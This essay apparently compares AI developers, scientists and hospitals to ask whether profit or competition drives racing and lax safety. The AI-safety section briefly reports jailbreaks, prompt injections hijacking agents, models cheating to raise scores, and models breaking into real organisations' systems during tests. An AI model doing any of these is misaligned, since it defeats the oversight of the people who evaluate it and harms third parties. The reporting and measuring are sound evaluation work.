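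Researchers who check their score often enough can end up fitting their system to the particular questions in the test. In 2015 a team at Baidu claimed a record on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. The organisers banned the team for a year after finding that it had checked its results at least 200 times in about six months, despite a limit of two checks a week. Baidu is a profit-driven company, but an academic team would have had the same temptation.

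Tuning models to a benchmark can do less damage than one might expect. For "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but their ranking hardly changed. Recht's team concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that years of competition on the old ones had not caused the drop.

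None of these studies shows that competition from a rival made anyone careless. Researchers may simply know their own method better than the baseline, or lack the computing power for more runs. To identify racing, one would need to compare how the same people work with and without competitors.

### The rush to solve protein structures

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after the person who first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein quote him in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) and test the same idea on structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most grow a crystal of the protein, direct X-rays at it and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. They then deposit the structure in the public Protein Data Bank. They can usually improve a structure by spending more time on it.

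Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists who may be working on the same protein without knowing it. Leaving aside the cost of waiting for a reward, a project is worth

P × Q(m) × [π × a + (1 − π) × b]

to a scientist. P is the project's potential, Q(m) its quality after m months of work, and π the chance of finishing first. The first team receives a share a of the credit and the second a smaller share b. An extra month of work raises quality but reduces the chance of being first. Potential multiplies the whole expression, so it gives no direct reason to hurry. It does so indirectly, by attracting rivals. If a and b were equal, rivals would give no reason to hurry either.

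To measure potential, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank. They measured quality by combining the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back from the fitting, and the share of implausible angles between atoms. The archive calculates or verifies these figures, so scientists can't inflate them. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, often run the tests that support their own claims.

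The main comparison is between structures at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary laboratories, those with high potential were

- 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race between two teams, an increase of about 60 per cent;
- finished about two and a half months sooner, a reduction of 11 per cent; and
- 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

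Important proteins may also be harder to solve, but adjusting for their size, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins cannot explain most of it. However, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison. The data on time are also less complete, because they start when the crystal is exposed to X-rays and omit the months spent growing it.

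### Laboratories that did not need to be first

Structural-genomics groups provide a better test. Governments funded them to determine the structures of many kinds of protein and so make later discoveries easier. Their researchers cared less about being first, and only 19 per cent of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 per cent of those from ordinary laboratories.

The table shows how time and quality differed between low-potential and high-potential proteins in each kind of laboratory. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both kinds of laboratory, so Hill and Stein attribute the difference in the last column to competition.

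| From low to high potential | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray to deposit | About 2.5 months shorter | About 2 months longer | More than 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.4 standard deviations would move a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. The two kinds of laboratory produced structures of similar quality when potential was low, but the difference grew as potential rose.

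The structural-genomics groups were faster overall, averaging 0.6 years from X-ray to deposit against 1.7 years elsewhere, partly because they seldom wrote a paper before depositing the structure. The evidence of racing is that ordinary laboratories worked faster when the prize was larger, while the structural-genomics groups took longer. The structural-genomics groups' quality still fell somewhat as the prize grew, either because they cared a little about priority or because important proteins are harder in ways that size does not capture.

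Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that almost certainly had a rival, and others one that almost certainly did not. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Their score on an index of six precautions was 3.4 per cent lower, and they planned 5 to 10 per cent less of the most substantial precautions, such as repeating key experiments. Because the scientists were assigned at random, the difficulty of the protein can't explain these differences. But the scientists reported only what they intended to do, and only about a tenth of those contacted completed the survey.

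A larger survey covered other fields, including physics, ecology and social psychology, but not computer science. Scientists in every field said they would work faster if they had a rival, and in most fields they said they would do fewer checks.

### Ways to reduce the reward for winning

Structural biologists once had an informal agreement not to race. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish the structure without competing. The agreement broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and scientists became secretive about their projects. The coordination-trap account predicts this result when nobody can enforce an agreement and breaking it becomes more tempting.

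Some journals have since tried to make second place more valuable. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to penalise a paper because a rival published a similar result shortly before. In Hill and Stein's model, such a promise narrows the gap between the rewards for first and second place. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, similarly tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with papers that appeared in roughly the four months before the deadline. Other scientists can still give the first team more attention under these rules.

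Competition can encourage effort and bring results out sooner, and Hill and Stein do not claim that science would be better without it. Astronomers interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) thought it could also improve quality when rival groups checked each other's results, though the need for credit led to premature publication and secrecy.

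### From proteins to AI

Hill and Stein found that university scientists hurried and took less care although they had no shareholders, so a race does not require the pursuit of profit. But the structural-genomics groups did not hurry in the same way, even though other laboratories around them were racing, so competition alone does not explain racing either. Motives also matter, and a funder can change the rewards that shape them.

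The US National Institutes of Health paid for the American structural-genomics programme and also funds many of the university laboratories that compete for priority, so public money alone does not explain the difference. The programme's researchers had to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, which they could do without being first. A government that wanted a careful AI laboratory would similarly have to avoid judging it by its rank. South Korea, by contrast, set its teams a target based on the world's best models.

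The comparison has weaknesses as evidence about ownership. Some of the ordinary laboratories belonged to companies, and Hill and Stein did not separate these from universities. Scientists who dislike racing may also have chosen to work in structural genomics, in which case their patience would be due more to who joined the programme than to its effect on them.

Machine-learning research has even closer ties to business. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019. Academics without such ties may still hope for a job at an AI company. A university team chasing a record could therefore be responding indirectly to commercial rewards, so it is a less clear test of the profit motive than a biologist with a permanent post.

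The harm from rushing academic work is also often easier to repair. A poor protein structure can delay the design of a drug, but other scientists can solve the protein again. In Hill and Stein's data, later structures recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. When someone improved a structure, the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. The total cost of repeated work since 1971 was between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An inflated benchmark score can usually be corrected too, but a company that releases a dangerous AI system too early may have no chance to correct its mistake.

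## Safety practices of corporate, state-linked and open-weight developers

Outsiders can judge how careful AI developers are by comparing what the developers publish, how they test their models and whether they have ever held one back. These comparisons are less precise than Hill and Stein's measurements of the quality of protein structures.

### Nine companies on the same measures

Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks. Each framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each capability, and states what the developer will do if a model reaches that threshold.

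For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their frameworks and other safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June. The overall score is the average of six grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The testing grade in the table covers tests by the company and by outsiders. The last column includes events after June.

| Company | First framework | Testing | Sharing information | Overall score | Model delayed or restricted by choice |
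|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | C+ | B+ | 2.66 | Mythos, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ | B- | 2.28 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | C+ | B- | 2.01 | No clear case |
| Meta | February 2025 | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | A Muse model, 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | F | D | 0.88 | No clear case |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | F | D | 0.87 | No clear case |
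| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | D- | D | 0.65 | No clear case |
| DeepSeek | None | F | D- | 0.47 | No clear case |
| Mistral | None | F | D- | 0.33 | No clear case |

The three leaders test new models for dangerous capabilities, including versions trained to help with any request, and let outsiders test them. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, which weakens the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. None of the nine companies ran a trial with human volunteers to measure how much its flagship model would help someone do harm. The experts found almost nothing to assess at the four that received an F for testing.

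The US government ordered or requested some of the release delays in 2026, so those delays are evidence of its caution rather than the developers'. In April, Anthropic itself decided to give Mythos only to a few trusted organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. In June, however, the government barred the company from releasing it to foreigners for about two and a half weeks, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77*.

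### The indexes grouped by ownership and openness

The second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures only disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about matters such as training data, computing power and risk tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the researchers had made several questions harder. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

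Neither index covers state laboratories, charities or volunteer groups, so they allow comparisons only between types of company. The table gives average scores, with the number of companies in brackets.

| Group | Safety Index (0 to 4.3) | Transparency Index (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporations (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 2.47 (2) | 41 (2) |
| Other investor-owned companies | 1.04 (5) | 42 (10) |
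| Partly state-owned (Z.ai) | 0.88 (1) | Not covered |
| Founder-funded (DeepSeek) | 0.47 (1) | 32 (1) |
| Open weights | 0.64 (4) | 50 (5) |
| Closed weights | 1.78 (5) | 35 (8) |
| United States | 1.78 (5) | 43 (9) |
| China | 0.74 (3) | 29 (2) |
| Elsewhere | 0.33 (1) | 42 (2) |

The two public benefit corporations lead the Safety Index by a wide margin but disclose no more than other companies. Their legal form may not be the reason for the lead. People who worried about dangerous AI founded both companies, and that worry could explain both their unusual structure and their testing. OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation only in October 2025, two years after it began publishing its framework.

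Open developers score lower than closed ones on safety but higher on transparency. Their lead in transparency comes mostly from IBM, without which they would average 39. Their low safety scores are hard to interpret because, in the grouping used for that index, all the open developers are foreign and all the closed ones are American. Moving Meta, which has published some models and kept others closed, to the open group changes the safety averages only to 0.77 for open developers and 1.90 for closed ones. The safety scores of the five American companies range from 0.65 to 2.66, a wider gap than the one between the open and closed averages.

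Transparency differs most by business model. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) score 68 on average, and the other nine average 29. Chiang expected business customers to push developers towards whatever raised shareholder value. Judging by these scores, such customers also seem to want to know what they are buying.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a reason why they might pay for safety as well. In his model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

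a + b / n^β

where n is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, b is how much accidents cost and β is how quickly training prevents them. If β is 0.5, four times as much training halves the cost of accidents. A firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every customer and it can recover only part of that benefit through its fees. Tsoy's model covers errors such as bad legal advice and excludes catastrophes, which harm many people who are not customers.

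### What the scores leave out

The amount a company discloses does not necessarily show how safe its models are. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify companies' claims. This puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, because they must submit safety assessments to their regulator but need not publish them. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this disadvantage. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not prepare reports.

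The institute is also an advocate, and it organised an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Two of the index's ten measures of information sharing are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral did neither, and told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models.

### The promise made in Seoul

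At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made the same promises, which allows a more even comparison. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set the level at which risks become intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

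By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to a count by METR. The last row overlaps with the others.

| Signatories | Signed | Published |
|---|---|---|
| American | 11 | 9 |
| Chinese | 3 | 0 |
| From other countries | 6 | 3 |
| State-linked, from any country | 3 | 1 |

The three state-linked signatories were Zhipu and two developers from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon. G42 published its framework in February 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute was not on METR's list, and there is no public sign that it has published one since. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither Zhipu nor Mistral, a French company with private investors, had a framework as of June 2026.

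The Abu Dhabi developers answer to the same ruling family, so government ownership alone cannot explain why G42 published and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. G42 had a stronger commercial reason to reassure Americans, because it needed American chips and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it a month before the Seoul summit. The institute had turned to smaller models by then and may have thought they posed no severe risk, though it had still made the promise.

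### Government tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards institute, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with four American models, one of which, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also had open weights.

One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In another test, the evaluators hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions.

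An obvious objection to the tests is that a rival government ran them. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluators also counted how often models repeated the Chinese government's claims, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

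DeepSeek had published its own tests of R1 in Nature two weeks earlier. It concluded that the model alone was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and safer with the filters DeepSeek runs on its own service. But people who download R1 don't get those filters. DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbreak could make the model produce workable plans for explosives, and that further training could remove its protections. The two sides therefore agree that R1 has this kind of weakness but disagree about how large it is.

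Tests by a private company, Gray Swan, found a similar pattern in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. An open model from Nvidia was the worst at resisting hidden instructions, with attackers compromising it 94.3 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best, at 2.3 per cent. Both companies are American, which suggests that openness matters apart from nationality, though Nvidia's model may also be smaller and less capable than Google's.

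Results varied widely among closed models too. Gray Swan measured how often models cheated to get a good score instead of completing the task, and found rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, so outsiders have reason to want independent confirmation of the result for OpenAI's model.

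A newer index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. A good score does not rule out other dangers, such as an agent breaking into a computer system while pursuing an innocent task.

### A framework from a state-backed laboratory

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a "Frontier AI Risk Management Framework" with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. No Chinese company that signed in Seoul had published such a framework by then. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which China's approval tests largely omit.

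The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. Crossing the yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and more careful release, and crossing the red line calls for a halt to development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and American models and found none over a red line. Most were over the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most were also over it for biological and chemical risks.

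This is good evidence that a state-backed laboratory can take severe risks seriously and say so publicly, but weaker evidence of restraint. The framework's guidelines are voluntary, and the laboratory was no longer building models that led the field, so it gave up little by recommending a red line that its own models were unlikely to reach.

### Anthropic's pledge and its pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its promise, in place since 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Armstrong model predicts this kind of rule, since in the model a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

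OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its experts described a common principle that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". This is the second sign of racing, at least in the companies' written policies. Meta is a listed company and Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of another, but OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, and its legal duty to consider the public did not prevent the change.

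Their conduct that summer was better than the new wording suggested. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training that summer, and neither company waited for the other to agree. But the pauses followed embarrassing incidents and left other work running, so it is hard to judge from them whether either company would stop for long while a rival caught up.

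### The calls to slow down

By June, both companies had said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that they attached heavy conditions, requiring several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

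Amodei went further in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Laboratory staff also called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns without one.

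The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI later allowed at least some form of embedded evaluators, and that Amodei had published a second essay on what he wanted from legislation. The rivals thus found it easiest to match a step that barely slows them down. They made no comparable commitment on pace, where the first to slow down would lose the most.

Even companies willing to slow down together might hesitate to agree on it, because American competition law restricts deals between rivals. The law is meant to protect customers from profit-seeking firms, but it may therefore help keep those firms racing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that laboratories may be deterred from agreeing to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold, because regulators could treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. In 2024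 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

Anthropic was meanwhile becoming a more ordinary company. It first sold shares to the public in late 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Comparing its conduct before and after the sale will be useful, because the same leaders will be running the same laboratory with new shareholders.

### Separating ownership from country, openness and size

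Company size explains little of the difference in safety practices. Anthropic was a two-year-old start-up when it published the first safety framework in 2023, while Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, still had none in 2026. Large companies can afford more tests, but xAI received a D- for testing despite being well funded.

A developer's country matters more. None of the Chinese companies in the Seoul group or the Safety Index had published a framework. They answer to a regulator that asks for private reports about other risks, which explains this better than a political ban on such documents would. The Shanghai laboratory's work makes such a ban unlikely. The Future of Life Institute criticises the companies for leaving the most severe dangers to government guidance, an approach it calls "complete passivity".

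Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can no longer filter its answers, watch for misuse or withdraw it, regardless of who owns the developer. Open developers therefore need to do more of their safety work before release, but all four open developers in the Safety Index got an F for testing and an F or D- for safety frameworks.

These comparisons show no clear effect of ownership. Investor-owned companies have both the best and the worst overall scores in the Safety Index, and state-linked developers in the same city treated the same promise differently. But the indexes cover so few developers outside ordinary corporate ownership that they could easily miss a moderate effect.

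## Why these cases are a weak test of the profit motive

An ideal test would compare two identical AI laboratories facing the same rivals, with only one, chosen at random, allowed to pay profits to its owners. If one then raced harder, the profit motive would be the likely reason. Nobody can run that experiment, and all nine cases fall short of it.

| Case | Closest available comparison | Why it falls short |
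|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a charity | The same laboratory before and after 2019 | It changed form because its leaders wanted to grow |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | The board's decisions and the managers' | The company already had investors, and its staff held shares |
| DeepSeek | The same laboratory before and after June 2026 | Its founder could profit throughout |
| Fifth Generation | Government programmes and companies in the same years | Governments paid for research, while companies had to sell products |
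| China's subsidised models | Officials and the companies they paid | The officials did not build models |
| China's approval rules | Launches, which need approval, and training, which does not | A regulator does not compete |
| National language models | Public programmes and commercial laboratories | The public programmes had far less computing power |
| Open-model collectives | Volunteers and the companies they copied | The volunteers could not reach the frontier |
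| Academic competition | Ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups | Few of either had shareholders, and they studied proteins |

### What else could explain the results

A nonprofit's rivals are usually companies, so when it races, it may be reacting to their pursuit of profit. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, raised its founding team's salaries by more than half when it expected counter-offers from DeepMind, which Google owned. Those counter-offers might have been smaller if every AI laboratory had been a nonprofit. None of the cases shows how developers would behave without for-profit rivals.

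The people around a nonprofit can also have money at stake. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's board gave way after a revolt by employees, many of whom were about to sell shares.

Developers that refuse to race tend to leave the frontier, and fewer people study them once they have. EleutherAI, for example, stopped building ever larger models and now seldom features in arguments about the AI race. Suppose that ten of 20 nonprofits race, and that six of those ten keep up with the leaders, but only one of the other ten does. The frontier will then contain seven nonprofits, six of which race. An observer who looked only at the frontier would conclude that 86 per cent of nonprofits race, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

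A shortage of money can look like restraint. The Swiss team behind Apertus plans to make its next large model as big as its machines allow, although it seems patient compared with commercial laboratories.

Governments that don't seek profit may race because of national rivalry instead. DARPA, for example, won its budget from Congress by warning about Japan. If a state programme races as hard as a company, profit may contribute nothing to racing, or national rivalry may have replaced it as the motive.

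Developers may also seek investors because racing is expensive. OpenAI in 2019 and DeepSeek in 2026 both sought investors after their leaders decided to expand. The developers that race hardest may therefore have investors even if the investors did not cause them to race.

These problems distort the evidence in different directions, so no single correction would deal with them all. Competition with firms and between countries makes developers without shareholders look more like firms, while lack of money makes them look more careful.

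### Explanations that fit any result

If a charity races, people who blame profit can say that capitalism has captured it through its staff, customers or competitors. If a developer holds back, people who blame the coordination trap can say that it has dropped out and no longer matters, or that it never wanted to win. Because both sides have these replies, nothing a nonprofit does could prove either of them wrong.

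Even a refusal to slow down is ambiguous evidence of a laboratory's motives. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow down less than it does. The risk therefore falls much less than it would if a rule held every laboratory to that pace. A laboratory that cared about neither money nor winning might still refuse to slow down because it saw little point in doing so alone.

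Supporters of the profit-motive account would have to say in advance what counts as capture. They could measure it by how much of a developer's income comes from customers and investors, and how much of its employees' wealth depends on its success. If developers that scored low on both measures raced one another as hard as firms do, the account would be wrong. University structural biologists come close to this, because they had no shareholders and hurried to beat other scientists, most of whom had none either. Supporters could reply that the biologists were competing for jobs and grants, but if those count as profit, then so does almost any reward.

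Supporters of the coordination-trap account would have to judge how much a developer wants to win before they see whether it races, perhaps from its founders' letters or a funder's instructions. Otherwise they can always say afterwards that a patient developer did not mind losing. They would also have to accept it as evidence against their account if developers with the same rivals and money raced much less once nobody could take a profit, or if a careful developer stayed at the frontier for years.

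### Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

American hospitals offer a much better test of ownership. Nonprofit, government and for-profit hospitals often serve the same towns and the same insurers, and many have changed hands. Between 1984 and 1995, 180 hospitals became for-profit and 148 went the other way, according to Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*

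In *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector* (2001), the economists Tomas Philipson and Darius Lakdawalla explain their theory of why nonprofit and for-profit hospitals coexist. In their theory, the people behind a nonprofit may value treating patients for its own sake. If a nonprofit hospital receives a price p for each patient and its donors value each treatment at v, it behaves like a profit-maximising hospital that receives p + v, and so treats more patients.

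For example, suppose treating y patients costs 50 + y²/2 and the price is 10 per patient. A for-profit hospital maximizes its profit by treating 10 patients, which costs 100 and brings in 100, so it breaks even. A nonprofit whose donors value each treatment at 2 will treat 12 patients. That costs 122 and brings in 120, and donations or tax breaks cover the loss. The nonprofit would be willing to stay open at any price down to 8, whereas the for-profit hospital would close if the price stayed below 10. With enough such donors, nonprofits could drive for-profit hospitals out of the market.

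In this theory, founders choose nonprofit status because they care about something other than profit and want the tax breaks and donations. *Nonprofit Production and Competition* adds that they give up more profit by choosing it when a firm could earn a lot. A simple comparison of nonprofits with firms therefore can't separate the effect of the legal form from that of the founders' preferences.

The theory also suggests that a nonprofit could race harder than a firm. If the founders of an AI charity valued having the most capable model for its own sake, they would build more than a firm facing the same prices. Donors who shared that aim would press for it much as investors press for returns. By contrast, Glaeser and Shleifer argue that a ban on distributing profit protects quality. Malani, Philipson and David write in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* that there is no accepted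 theory of how nonprofits behave.

### The medical arms race

Hospitals also raced each other, in what economists called the "medical arms race". In the 1970s insurers largely paid hospitals whatever their care cost, so a hospital could buy expensive equipment to attract doctors and patients and pass the cost on to insurers. Its neighbours then had a reason to buy the same equipment. *The Impact of Hospital Market Structure on Patient Volume* (Robinson and Luft, 1985) found in 1972 data that costs were higher where hospitals had more competitors nearby. Most American hospitals were nonprofit, so owners' demand for profit cannot explain the whole pattern.

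Later research weakened the evidence for a race among hospitals. *Is Hospital Competition Wasteful?* found "minimal support" for the idea in California. A large city has more hospitals and more patients who need specialised care, so several hospitals may offer the same service without copying one another. The same objection applies to counts of duplicate AI models in China, where demand for chatbots was also growing.

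Payment rules also changed in the 1980s. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay a fixed price for each hospital stay, and private insurers became choosier about which hospitals they would pay for. Most studies using data from after 1990 find that competition reduced spare capacity and costs, according to The Incidental Economist's *Hospital competition and the medical arms race*. Research by Kessler and McClellan, summarised by Stanford GSB (2000), suggests that managed care, in which insurers control spending more closely, weakened the arms race. Changing how hospitals were paid seems to have reduced the racing without any change in ownership.

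### Hospitals that changed owners

When a hospital converts to or from for-profit ownership, its building and town stay the same, so researchers can compare it before and after. Picone and colleagues followed 73,503 admissions of older patients to 3,645 hospitals, of which 133 became for-profit and 81 stopped being for-profit. They adjusted for each patient's age, illnesses and ability to live independently, and for lasting differences between hospitals. They also checked whether care was already getting worse before the conversion.

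In the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, a patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was about 9 percentage points higher than it had been five or more years before the conversion, with a wide margin of error (about 2 to 17 points). After three years the increase had disappeared in the main analysis, though about 5 points remained in another version. Staffing fell most in the two years when deaths rose, and profit margins eventually rose by about 6 points. Mortality did not rise at hospitals that stopped being for-profit, which makes disruption from a change of owner a less likely explanation, but the sample included only 949 admissions to those hospitals.

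Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, found no effect on deaths in hospital but more complications from pneumonia. Outsiders can easily connect a death on the ward with the hospital, but not a death months later. If new owners save money in ways that outsiders cannot see, researchers have to measure those hidden changes. The same would apply to an AI company's unpublished safety tests.

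Other researchers, Joynt, Orav and Jha, found no harm when they compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not convert, using the two years before and after each change. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* reports that the conversions did not lower the quality of care, and Healio (2014) reports that they did not improve it either. In the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the focus on ownership "a distraction".

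The largest of these changes in control came when governments privatised public hospitals. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared 258 hospitals privatised between 2000 and 2018 with 802 that stayed public. On average, privatised hospitals earned about 6 per cent more per patient and treated 8 per cent fewer patients. Admissions of patients on Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes, fell by 15 per cent.

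Of the privatised hospitals, 28 per cent went to for-profit companies and the rest to nonprofits. The number of patients rose by 6.6 per cent under for-profit operators and fell by 14.6 per cent under nonprofit ones. If growth is the closest equivalent to racing in this market, the for-profit operators raced more. But governments did not choose the operators at random, and for-profit companies may have picked hospitals with better prospects.

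In a later version, Duggan and colleagues estimate that by the end of the period the privatisations were causing about 920 additional deaths and saving local governments $694 million each year. Since most of the new operators were nonprofits, owners taking profits cannot be the only cause. In SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, Duggan said that the profit motive is "embedded throughout the health care system". Someone could use that remark to excuse anything a nonprofit hospital did. With hundreds of conversions, though, researchers can at least ask whether for-profit operators behave differently under the same insurers.

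The hospital studies suggest that ownership sometimes matters and that its effect depends on the period and on what researchers measure. Researchers needed data on thousands of hospitals in many separate local markets to reach even that conclusion. AI has only about ten leading developers, and they mostly compete in one world market.

### Release timing before and after a change of owner

Researchers could copy the conversion studies by measuring how quickly a developer releases models before and after its ownership changes. Anthropic's first public share sale in late 2026 and DeepSeek's planned listing in 2027 are suitable events, but because both companies were already for-profit, they would test the pressure for early returns rather than the profit motive itself. Researchers would need to compare each company with developers whose owners stayed the same, because new chips speed up everyone.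 As in the hospital studies, they would also have to check whether the developer was already speeding up before the change.

For each model, researchers would need the dates when training ended, when safety testing began and ended, and when the model was released. They would also need the developer's spending on computing. Most public data covers only release dates. Epoch AI keeps an archive of release dates and scores, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses it to estimate that the typical time between advances at five leading laboratories is roughly 2.6 to 4.8 months.

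A developer that makes one advance every four months would provide only six intervals in the two years before a share sale and six in the two years after. If the intervals had a standard deviation of two months, their average would have to change by more than about two and a quarter months to be distinguishable from chance. Researchers would therefore have to combine data from several changes of ownership.

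A laboratory can also race internally without releasing anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes restraint harder. The dates when training ended would reveal some of that progress.

### Responses to a rival's launch

A second test would compare how quickly commercial and noncommercial developers release models after a rival's launch. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes speculation that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but says no public evidence confirms it.

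Even by chance, a model release would often come soon after a rival's launch. If seven rivals each release a model about every four months, at least one will release a model in the two weeks after any given date more than half the time. To show that launches prompt faster releases, researchers would have to compare the weeks after a launch with ordinary weeks, and exclude periods when a conference or a new chip affected all developers.

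Some of the data already exists. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 releases from leading developers and 36 from others, with sources for the dates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) matches open and closed releases to their scores on LMArena, a leaderboard, so researchers could tell whether a launch threatened a rival. They would still need each developer's planned release dates, because a launch that looks like a response to a rival may have been planned months earlier.

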